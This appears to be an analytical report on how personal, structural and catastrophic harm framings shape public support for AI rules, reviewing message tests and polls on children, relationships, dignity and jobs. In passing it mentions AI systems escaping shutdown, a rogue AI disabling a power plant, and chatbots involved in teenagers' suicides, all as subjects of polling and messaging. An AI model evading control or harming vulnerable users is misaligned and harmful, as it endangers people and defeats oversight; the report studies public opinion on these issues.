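# Personal and structural harm framings and public support for AI safety rules

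## Harm framings, survey experiments and the rules in question

People who want rules on artificial intelligence (AI) have to win over a public that is uneasy about it for many different reasons. A campaign for the United States Congress to require safety tests on powerful AI models before companies release them, for example, has perhaps thirty seconds of a voter's attention. It can open with a teenager who came to depend on a chatbot, the loss of office jobs, the concentration of wealth and influence in a few companies, or the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Each opening can lead to the same demand. Campaigners, pollsters and academics disagree about which opening wins the most support for which rules, and some doubt that the choice matters much.

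### What a framing is

Communication researchers call this kind of choice framing. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) quotes the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out in a text, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Strictly speaking, framing changes the emphasis and leaves the facts the same, but writers of campaign messages seldom keep to this strict sense. A reader who has never heard of a teenager harmed by a chatbot learns something new from a message about one. If her opinion then changes, the change may be due mostly to the new information and very little to the emphasis.

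A harm framing emphasizes one kind of harm as the reason for acting. A personal harm framing is about injury to identifiable people and their close ties, and covers children, relationships, mental health and dignity. An example is "A chatbot told a lonely thirteen-year-old that it understood her better than her parents did." A structural harm framing is about how society is arranged, meaning the labour market, the distribution of wealth and the concentration of power. An example is "A few companies are using AI to replace millions of workers, and the gains are going to their owners." A catastrophic-risk framing is about large-scale disaster, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and human extinction. An example is "Companies are building AI systems that nobody may be able to shut down."

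### Where personal ends and structural begins

The line between personal and structural harms is blurred. "AI may take your job" is a personal message and "AI is reshaping the labour market" is a structural one, though both are about work. Harms to dignity are just as hard to classify. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper that argues for mobilising the public on AI, report that people in focus groups who worried about work talked about respect and being replaceable as well as pay. Someone who fears that a machine will make her skills worthless is describing an injury to her own standing caused by a change in the economy.

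People distinguish between AI's effects on society and on themselves when a pollster asks them to. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves.

According to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), people tend to see AI as a neutral tool, so they blame any harm on whoever misused it and underestimate the need to regulate the industry. The institute, an American non-profit that researches how to communicate social issues, calls this habit of mind "bad actors, not rigged systems". Its companion toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), therefore advises communicators to name who controls AI, whose interests shape its design, who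 gains and who bears the risk. Personal stories don't always reinforce the "bad actor" habit, because who suffers and who is at fault are separate matters. For example, a story about one child can trace the harm to a company's decision to design its chatbot for maximum use.

Not all message testers divide harms into personal and structural. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast "proximate" harms, those close to daily life, with existential risk, and they count harms to both jobs and children as proximate. The message-testing firm Engagious sorts harms by time. Its script, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), moves from current problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy) to emerging and then future ones. A finding that "proximate" or "current" harms persuade people therefore does not show whether personal or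 structural harms do.

This report classifies messages as personal or structural by the harm they name, regardless of whom they blame. Messages about jobs, wages and who owns AI count as structural, even when they address the reader as "you". Messages about children, relationships, mental health and the feeling of being treated as less than human count as personal. A message about work that emphasizes the worker's worth as a person more than her wage belongs partly to both categories.

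### Four families of rules

"Regulating AI" can refer to very different rules, and people who support one may not support another. Most of the rules in this debate fall into four groups.

Companion-chatbot and child-safety rules apply to chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants, and to children's use of AI more widely. An age limit is the simplest example. Labour and redistribution measures address lost work and income, for instance through a stronger government safety net for workers whom AI displaces. Competition and ownership rules concern who controls AI companies and who collects the profits. One proposal would give the public equity stakes in AI companies. Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both put forward versions of it in June 2026, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong.

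Frontier oversight covers the developers of the most capable models. Engagious tested several such measures with its focus groups: government testing of AI systems for risks, a requirement that companies report concerning incidents, and a "kill switch" to turn off an AI system in a crisis.

Each framing has an obvious match among these families of rules, but a campaign can use it to support another. The campaign in the opening example might use a story about a child to win support for tests on frontier models. Some instruments, such as mandatory testing, also serve more than one family. A law could require companies to test a chatbot's effects on children before release, and it could also require them to test whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon.

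Other AI rules fit none of the four. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, classifies measures by the harm they address and begins with misinformation and with bias in automated decisions. Engagious included export controls on AI chips and local control over data centres in the same script as its frontier measures.

### How researchers measure support

"Message test" is a loose term for studies that compare how audiences respond to different messages. Their methods vary widely, and they are often cited alongside ordinary opinion polls, which don't compare messages.

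In an opinion poll, researchers ask a representative sample the same questions and report the share who gave each answer. Polls are useful for measuring how common an opinion is and how it varies between groups, but the answers depend on the question. In a March 2026 poll of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, 57 per cent said AI was advancing too fast, while 44 per cent called themselves optimistic about its future and 41 per cent pessimistic. Campaigners and industry lobbyists could each cite these results. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the research, adds that support varies widely with the task people imagine using AI for. Even a well-worded poll doesn't show what would change people's minds, because it doesn't present them with new arguments.

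MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against each other. Respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling, repeating this with different sets until researchers can place every message on one scale. Trippenbach and colleagues used it on 18 messages. In the simplest kind of scoring, a message that appeared 100 times and was picked as best 40 times and as worst 15 times gets (40 − 15) / 100 = 0.25. Having to choose stops people from rating everything highly. But the scores are relative, so they don't show how many people a message persuades, and they would change if it were compared with a different set of messages. Respondents are also judging which message seems compelling, which is a guess about persuasion.

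In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial as they listen to a script, so that researchers can see the reaction to each line and revise the script. In its first round, in July 2026, Engagious found that the line "AI is making people dumber" was poorly received because people who used AI did not think it had made them dumber. In August it tried "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better. But the groups are small, and people hear each passage after everything before it in the script, so a line's good score may be partly due to an earlier line.

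A survey experiment is the only one of these methods that measures persuasion directly. Researchers assign respondents at random to see different messages or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Those who see no message, or a neutral one, form the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the message, so a difference in their answers, beyond what chance would produce, is the work of the message. That difference is the treatment effect:

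treatment effect = average answer of those who saw the message − average answer of the control group

In a March 2020 survey paid for by the Charles Koch Foundation, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults about developing, funding and banning AI, and combined the answers into a scale of support from 0 to 4. People who saw no framing averaged 2.50. Those who first read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems averaged 2.59, and those who read that it brought many dangers and could end humanity averaged 2.41. The effects of +0.09 and −0.09 were not statistically significant, but the 0.18 gap between the two messages was. Without a control group, the researchers would have seen that gap and missed how little either message changed support compared with no framing.

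Each framing in that experiment was a single sentence, and respondents answered the questions immediately after reading it. Bingaman and colleagues point out that longer or repeated messages might have a larger effect. Survey respondents are also paid to read the message, so a treatment effect doesn't show how many people would notice it on a phone or at their door.

Some organisations test the same messages with several methods. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, focus groups and survey experiments with a total of 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024. Interviews and focus groups help explain why a phrase confuses people, and experiments measure the size of its effect.

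### Worry, support, salience and action

A message can do well on one outcome and badly on another, so a claim that a framing "works" means little unless the reader knows which outcome the researchers measured. Four outcomes are easy to confuse.

Worry is how much harm people expect, or how anxious they are about it. Stated support is whether they say they favour a rule. The two do not always go together. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 42 per cent of Americans expected AI's effects on the country over the next decade to be negative, while 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it. At least 23 per cent therefore wanted more regulation without expecting AI's effects to be negative.

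Raising worry may also leave support unchanged. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made respondents slightly more worried about their work but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

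Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. (Entman's definition of framing also uses the word "salient", but to mean prominent within a text.) Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Salience matters because a legislator can safely ignore a rule that most voters favour but few think about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions settle the outcome on issues of low salience.

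Action means things people do, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or giving money. The best evidence that action and attitudes can diverge comes from a study of issues other than AI rules. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with an AI chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot urged the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and talked with the control group about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

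The researchers also compared different versions of the conversation. The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two outcomes was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, neither distinguishable from zero, though with so few versions the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. A plausible explanation is that attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. In the second experiment, instructions to argue from facts about the issue also produced the largest gain in support for the petition and the smallest in signatures. A campaign that chooses its message by stated support may therefore choose one that wins over doubters when it needs signatures from people who already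 agree.

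## The case for leading with children, relationships and dignity

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses surveys and media to draw attention to AI, thinks campaigners should begin with harms that people already recognise in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues give the fullest argument for this. Two of them work at the foundation, one is from the agency Blue State, and one is from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

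All four take the risk of human extinction seriously, but they doubt that talking about it will win the rules that could reduce it. They expect lobbyists to get their way as long as AI remains a low priority for the public. They cite the cryptocurrency industry's success in American politics, which supporters of AI are now trying to repeat with their own super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Only public pressure could offset that money, and in their view three years of prominent extinction warnings had produced very little of it. They would instead lead with jobs, or with children and relationships.

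### Why extinction warnings may fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons, and the best known concerns death. According to terror management theory, which social psychologists developed in the 1980s, people reminded of death cling to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, then play down or reject whatever reminded them. On this account, a slogan such as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book about AI, would catch people's attention and then lose it, because most would push the thought away.

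People, including highly educated ones, are also bad at judging exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months is 1,024 times as large after five years, but a person who extends the first six months in a straight line expects it to be 11 times as large. Many arguments for urgency about AI depend on such compounding, especially the idea that AI systems will help build better ones faster. An audience that expects linear growth will find the resulting scenarios far-fetched.

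The remaining reason is that people engage with what touches their own lives. A related finding in psychology, the self-reference effect, is that people remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. Hardly anyone can connect a machine takeover to their own experience. Most people know the idea from films, and the authors worry that this leads people to treat the real warning as fiction.

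All three reasons come from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates on messages about AI, and they call for controlled studies. The self-reference effect concerns memory and exponential growth bias concerns estimating quantities, so neither is much evidence about support for a law. The point about death also fits awkwardly with the paper's advice, because a story about a teenager's suicide is a reminder of death too. A defender could answer that a parent who hears such a story can do something about it, whereas extinction leaves people feeling helpless. That may be true, but it is a different theory from the one in the paper.

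The paper also discusses a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion even though no viewer had lived through such a war. The paper's explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, a message needs a harm that the audience can picture, but not necessarily a personal one. A large, visible AI accident could then make messages about catastrophic risk more persuasive by giving people something to picture.

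### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

For now, the AI harms people can picture most easily are the deaths of two American teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. Setzer's death became international news in October 2024 and Raine's in August 2025. Participants in the focus groups Trippenbach and colleagues describe repeatedly brought up both cases as examples of the worst that could happen.

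The paper attributes the power of these cases partly to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It acknowledges that the habit misleads people here, since someone who has just read about Raine will probably think such deaths are more common than they are. It still recommends using stories of real harm to raise the profile of AI, however common the harm is.

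Their evidence that the cases had a political effect comes from worldwide Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly in May 2023, when leading researchers and company heads signed a public statement on extinction risk, and hardly moved during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped each time the press covered a death. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with coverage of Raine.

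This is suggestive, but it is only one spike in searches. Some of them may have come from people following the official response, since state attorneys general had also taken up the issue. The paper describes search data as volatile and a poor guide to lasting mobilisation.

### Worries in five countries

*On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. The first finding in its press release was that 60 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human relationships, and 57 per cent about AI causing mass unemployment.

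Fifty-two per cent of parents said they would worry if their child formed a friendship with an AI. The figure for a romantic relationship is 67 per cent in the press release and 69 per cent in Trippenbach and colleagues. The foundation also asked whether a partner's deep emotional or romantic relationship with an AI would count as infidelity, and 50 per cent of Americans and 37 per cent of French respondents said yes. These responses predate the news about Raine.

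The three-point gap between relationships and jobs is weak evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about AI's social effects matches or exceeds concern about jobs, but one of the polls they cite shows slightly more concern about jobs. In that Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, about two-thirds of Americans feared that people would replace human relationships with AI companions, and 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

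Both surveys also named the worry for respondents. When Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* asked people to describe in their own words how AI would change things over the next five years, job loss and economic displacement came up most often, by a wide margin. About one in five of those who answered mentioned workers losing out to AI or wealth going to its owners. People may readily accept a worry about relationships when a pollster suggests it but seldom raise it themselves.

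These figures are also hard to use against catastrophic-risk messages. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, the same share as for relationships, so stated concern gives no reason to prefer one subject over the other. Their case rests on what people find likely, close to home and worth acting on, and they ran a message test to measure this.

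### The October 2025 message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers ran an online MaxDiff test with 1,063 Americans. It compared 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and so saw about ten messages from each theme, counting repeats. Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the sample. The researchers weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

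The purpose was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The six themes included two about personal harm, two about structural harm and two about catastrophe:

| Theme | Kind of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Structural | Highest average score |
| Children | Personal | Second, with the least variation between messages |
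| Weapons of mass destruction | Catastrophic | Modest |
| Inequality | Structural | More often picked as least compelling |
| Mental Health | Personal | More often picked as least compelling; one message pulled the average down |
| Existential Risk | Catastrophic | Lowest average score |

People seem to have responded to particular subjects, and the ranking does not favour personal harms over structural ones. Jobs, a structural theme, came first and a personal theme came second, and each kind of harm also had a theme in the bottom half. Economic themes did not all do equally well, since Inequality ranked below Jobs.

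The best evidence for leading with children is that the three messages about them scored more alike than those on any other theme, so a campaign that chose this subject was less likely to pick a weak message. The theme also ranked second among people without children and did particularly well with women and people over 65. The authors also draw on their focus groups, where people cared deeply about work but rarely saw losing a job to AI as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Worried parents may be quicker to demand change from others.

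Mental Health is harder to interpret. One of its three messages quoted an imagined user who said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. That message did badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can decide a theme's rank. Public concern about the subject itself has grown. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that the share of Americans who were very concerned about this rose from 35 per cent in June 2025 to 43 per cent in spring 2026, and from 29 to 45 per cent among adults under 30.

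The test offers little support for the paper's faith in vivid stories. On both Jobs and Children, messages that plainly stated a risk did better than stories, and better than appeals to consensus or to what other people think. The paper calls the weaker stories "detached", and a true story about a named child might have done better than an invented speaker, though the test did not settle this.

Some of the paper's conclusions go beyond its data. The abstract calls Existential Risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it came worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper also recommends "Children & Relationships" as a subject and names dignity and mental health among the harms to start from, but the test had no theme for relationships or dignity, and Mental Health did poorly.

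Like any MaxDiff exercise, the test produced only relative scores, and it had no control group. Existential Risk could have finished last with a negative score even if all 18 messages had made people more supportive of regulation, and Jobs could have finished first even if none had. No participant signed a petition or answered a question about whether they supported a particular rule.

### Children

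Other polls show that Americans do want rules on AI for children. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws on AI). About 80 per cent wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children. About 40 per cent opposed children having AI friends or companions under any circumstances, and another 23 per cent opposed it but would allow it in exceptional cases. A further 30 per cent thought AI companions were all right as long as they did not replace human friends.

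*Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (Hayden, Toscano and Burchfiel, 2026) reports another poll for the institute, in which 75 per cent of parents supported a pause on AI in schools and 25 per cent opposed it, with support across the political spectrum. The figures include no undecided parents, so some of the 75 per cent may not feel strongly. In focus groups, Engagious found widespread concern about what AI does to children's education and development, even among people who didn't think it had harmed them.

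This evidence doesn't show that children are a uniquely persuasive subject. Toscano and Stone asked which harms should bring major fines or penalties for an AI company. Seventy per cent chose talking a depressed teenager into suicide, 70 per cent chose giving instructions to a terrorist, and 69 per cent chose an AI system that went rogue and shut down a power plant. About as many people wanted to punish companies for a catastrophe as for the death of one child. But the question assumes that the harm has already happened, which removes the doubt that makes warnings of catastrophe hard to believe.

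Worry about children also overlaps with worry about the economy. For example, a message about a daughter who may never find a first job is about a child but describes a structural harm. When the same survey asked parents what concerned them about their children's future, 38 per cent chose AI's effect on the children's job prospects, almost the same as the 39 per cent who chose the way technology is changing childhood. Both came below health (51 per cent), crime (50 per cent) and the quality of education (47 per cent).

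The closest thing to an experiment in this area is a study by Toscano and Stone, which randomly assigned each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one position on AI, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt candidates in many places, most clearly Republicans in strongly Republican states. The study shows that protecting children is a popular position for a candidate to hold, but not whether talking about children would win over a voter who was unsure about some other AI rule.

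### Relationships

Many Americans expect AI to damage human relationships, but few chatbot users say chatbots have hurt their own. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 50 per cent of Americans said AI would hurt people's ability to form meaningful relationships. When Pew asked chatbot users about their own relationships in February 2026, 15 per cent said chatbots hurt those relationships, 13 per cent said they helped and 72 per cent said they did neither. In a spring 2026 YouGov survey, 77 per cent of Americans thought they probably or definitely could not form a deep emotional bond with a chatbot, and 1 per cent said they already had.

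Estimates of how many people are at risk depend on how companion use is defined. Pew found that 4 per cent of American adults used chatbots for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27 per cent of adult internet users as "AI companion users". It counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement and advice on personal matters. Only 20 per cent of this group had turned to AI for company when lonely, which is about 5 per cent of adult internet users and close to Pew's figure. Campaigners who cite the 27 per cent as the share of people with an AI companion are including many who used chatbots only for entertainment.

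Among those users, 31 per cent considered their chatbot a friend, and 24 per cent would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Most users described benefits, and 51 per cent agreed that talking to AI made them feel better when stressed or upset. Yet a majority predicted that AI would increase social isolation and loneliness, while only 7 per cent said their own chatbot sometimes made them feel lonely.

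If people engage with what touches their own lives, a message about adults losing their human relationships should do badly with most adults, because they think it happens to others. Messages about children avoid this problem because a parent can imagine her child confiding in a chatbot even if she doesn't want to do so herself. Much of the strength of the relationships theme probably comes from parents, so a campaign that shifted its focus from teenagers to lonely adults might lose that strength. No study described here has tested this.

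### Dignity

The evidence on dignity is even thinner, partly because hardly anyone has measured it directly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer its importance from how people talk about work. They note that Americans worried about AI and jobs when unemployment was only 4.2 per cent, and take this as a sign that people fear for the quality of their work and the respect it brings. But people can fear future job losses when unemployment is low, so the figure is weak evidence. The focus-group comments about respect and being replaceable are stronger.

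Toscano and Stone came closest to testing a dignity message. They showed voters statements by five public figures without saying who had made them. One was by Pope Leo XIV, who called on the builders of AI to develop systems that reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life". Sixty per cent agreed with it, more than with any other statement. Forty-four per cent agreed with a statement by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and in favour of a rich and powerful elite. The most popular statement in favour of AI, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, got 38 per cent agreement.

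The Pope's lead gives some support to arguments from dignity, but his statement asked developers to behave morally, which is hard to disagree with, and it named no harm or law. Hawley's statement named an injury to people's worth and made a structural complaint about who gains from AI, and it drew much less agreement. The five statements also differed in length, tone and subject, so the survey cannot show that dignity made the difference. The good score for "dehumanizing" in Engagious's dial tests has a similar limit, because the line it replaced was in an earlier version of the script. A proper test would defend one proposed rule, such as a limit on using AI to manage workers, to one group with an argument from dignity and to another with an argument from wages.

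### The charge of moral panic

Some critics accept that messages about children are persuasive but object to the laws they produce. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank on technology policy, makes this argument. By ITIF's count, there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots in August 2026, and several in Congress. It argued that lawmakers were reusing flawed rules from the fight over social media and urged them not to "react to moral panic".

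It objects to how such rules affect everyone else. To keep minors off a chatbot, a company has to check every user's age, so adults must hand over identity documents or face scans. A broad duty to prevent "harm" to minors leaves companies guessing what counts, and a cautious company may block useful conversations about depression, eating disorders or sexuality. Loose definitions also cover products they weren't meant to. ITIF says an early version of one Senate bill, the CHAT Act, was presented as focusing on AI companions but would also have covered Apple's Siri. A ban for minors would take away support that is available at any hour, in a country where many rural areas lack mental-health professionals.

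ITIF cites documented cases of children who killed or severely injured themselves, in part because of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and says these cases reveal a clear need for better safeguards. It supports letting parents set a signal on a device that tells apps the user is a child. It also supports protocols that direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, which California and several other states already require of some chatbots. ITIF and the advocates therefore disagree less than the phrase "moral panic" implies, and they disagree most over age checks, bans and the word "addiction".

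Child-safety advocates reply that waiting is dangerous. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* argues that without regulation these products could shape how a whole generation approaches relationships and emotional support. The organisation, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, supports legislation to ban AI companions for minors. In October 2026 it held a summit where speakers including Chelsea Clinton and the former US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy discussed what AI means for children. Luscombe (2026) reported on the event for *Time* in *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*.

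Both sides argue from the history of social media. Advocates see it as a warning about what happens when lawmakers act late. ITIF thinks the research never showed that social media harms children on anything like the scale of tobacco or alcohol, and that lawmakers turned to bad remedies anyway. Readers who already have a view on social media will probably apply it to chatbots.

The moral-panic charge does identify a weakness in the case for vivid stories. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend them partly because they make a harm feel frequent, and a public that overestimates a danger may well accept a clumsy rule against it. But ITIF's evidence is only the bills themselves, which do not show that campaigns about children produce worse laws than campaigns about jobs or catastrophe would. Elected officials also correct some mistakes. The revised CHAT Act of July 2026 sorts chatbots into tiers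 and drops the ban on minors whose parents have not registered the account, and California's governor vetoed a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

Trippenbach and colleagues warn that opponents could dismiss AI risk as a moral panic, and that a campaign about children could end with parental controls and content warnings that calm the public and change little else. They want campaigners to use the same stories to demand safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and they believe these requirements could later extend to the most dangerous systems.

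## The case for leading with jobs and wages

Jobs ranked first in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, ahead of children. Job loss was also the top answer when Change Research asked Americans to describe AI's effects in their own words. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, shared by 64 per cent of people. Campaigners who lead with jobs can therefore start from a worry that people already have. They explain this worry by saying that people see AI as the latest development in an economy they already distrust.

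### An economy that people call rigged

*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 slide deck from Blue Rose Research, makes the fullest version of this argument. In the firm's December 2025 survey of 6,265 people, 61 per cent said their lives had become less affordable over the past year. When the firm offered two descriptions of the country, 64 per cent picked "rigged for the elite" and 26 per cent picked "mostly fair for everyone".

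People who think the system is rigged have little reason to believe reassuring forecasts about AI. In March 2026, 26 per cent of respondents trusted leaders in government and technology who say AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 67 per cent distrusted them. Blue Rose concludes that voters are less interested in whether AI is good or bad than in who is looking out for them. It thinks conversations about timelines and regulation miss the point.

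Trippenbach and colleagues reach a similar view from their surveys and earlier research. Richer people tend to be more optimistic about AI and to trust institutions more, while poorer people are more worried and more likely to feel that the system works against them. The researchers suggest that people judge AI as part of that system. If so, a campaign can connect AI to a complaint voters already have, without having to teach them much about AI.

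Some evidence supports the link. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey study in four countries, found that people's expectations about AI at work correlated with their beliefs about whether institutions are rigged and with their views on redistribution. Its author stresses that the analysis doesn't establish causes. For example, someone who already distrusts institutions may also expect the worst for her job. Blue Rose's slides are weaker evidence for the link, because the question about a rigged country comes from the December survey and most of the questions about AI and jobs come from March. The slides don't show that the people who call the country rigged are the same people who fear AI.

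The case for leading with jobs also draws on what people want government to do. In March, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people which of two priorities mattered more. Fifty-eight per cent chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits what tech companies can earn, and 20 per cent chose incentives for tech companies to keep innovating, even if that eliminates jobs. Trump voters also favoured helping workers, by 50 per cent to 24. On the form of that help, 54 per cent wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs for those who lost theirs, and 17 per cent preferred direct income support.

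Others on the American left read the public the same way. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that people want the gains from AI shared broadly and prefer a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, told The New Republic that Democrats cannot stop AI from putting some people out of work, and that they should push for shared benefits and a federal job guarantee.

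### Worry about the country and worry about oneself

Many more people worry about AI's effect on the country's jobs than about job losses in their own family. In the March survey, 79 per cent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses driven by AI, and the same share worried about young people finding fewer openings. Fifty-six per cent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year.

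The two figures aren't quite comparable, because only the question about respondents' own families had a time limit. A question with no time limit, about AI driving down wages "for people like you", got 72 per cent. Much of the 23-point gap may therefore come from the words "in the next year".

The personal figure is also sensitive to wording. When Blue Rose asked about a family member losing a job in the next year for any reason, 52 per cent were concerned, four points fewer than when it named AI as the cause. This is inconsistent, since losing a job for any reason includes losing it to AI. Naming AI probably brings to mind a threat that people would not otherwise have thought of.

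The gap does appear in surveys with other wordings. According to Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves*, a YouGov survey with the training company Udemy found that 72 per cent of Americans worried about AI's effect on the economy and 47 per cent about their own jobs. In Britain the figures were 70 and 39 per cent. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 56 per cent of voters thought AI hurt American job creation and 21 per cent thought it helped. Asked about their own lives, 30 per cent thought it hurt and 26 per cent thought it helped.

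People can reasonably believe both that AI will cause widespread job losses and that their own job is probably safe, though Digital Watch describes this as a psychological blind spot. If AI eliminated one job in five, it would be a national disaster, but a typical worker would still have an 80 per cent chance of keeping hers. Some people are surely overconfident, but the gap between the two beliefs alone doesn't show how many.

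Political scientists call concern about the country sociotropic and concern about oneself egotropic. If sociotropic concern alone can change people's views on policy, a campaign needn't convince them that their own jobs are at risk. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, found signs that it can. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three work tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Those who used it were no more afraid for their own jobs but became more supportive of progressive social policy. The researchers think these people expected to benefit and worried about others who would not.

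That is encouraging for anyone who wants a stronger safety net, but less so for supporters of AI rules, because the same people also became less likely to support government limits on the use of AI. However, Haslberger and colleagues tested the effect of using a chatbot, and a message about layoffs could well have a different effect.

### The dispute over Blue Rose's tests

Blue Rose also pooled survey experiments on more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos, tested between January 2025 and March 2026, and compared them by topic. Videos in the category it calls "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. This is stronger evidence of persuasion than a ranking of messages. The firm published the effects only as a chart of dots, which shows which topic had the largest effect but not the size of its lead in points.

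However, the analysis measured support for a political party, and none of its questions concerned a safety rule. Blue Rose's example script opens by claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. It then accuses large corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It offers an "American Stability Plan", funded by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI, that guarantees a new job, protected income of up to $250,000, health care and housing. A viewer who likes Democrats more after watching may be responding to free health care. The plan doesn't require testing of AI models or limit what companies may build.

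A message that helps one party could make a safety law harder to pass if the law needs votes from the other party. Blue Rose did not set out to measure this effect.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* attacks the polling as Democratic messaging presented as research. ITIF's main complaint is that the questions pose false choices. The 58-to-20 question makes respondents choose between helping workers at the expense of tech profits and helping tech companies at the expense of jobs. Anyone who thinks the country can have both innovation and support for workers has to pick a side or say "not sure", the answer 22 per cent gave. ITIF argues that this framing ignores the evidence that productivity growth raises living standards over time.

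This criticism is fair. Each option combines several things, including job creation, health care, profits and competition with other countries, so the result shows which package people prefer and very little about any one policy. The preference could still be real, since the half of Trump voters who chose the option favoring workers turned down one that promised America would outcompete the rest of the world.

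ITIF is less convincing when it says that Blue Rose primed people with language about a rigged economy. The phrase about stacking the deck comes from the firm's commentary, not from any question it printed, and the 64 per cent who called the country rigged could have called it mostly fair instead. ITIF also accuses the firm of burying its most balanced result, the near-even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future. But ITIF does not mention a January 2026 question on the same slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic.

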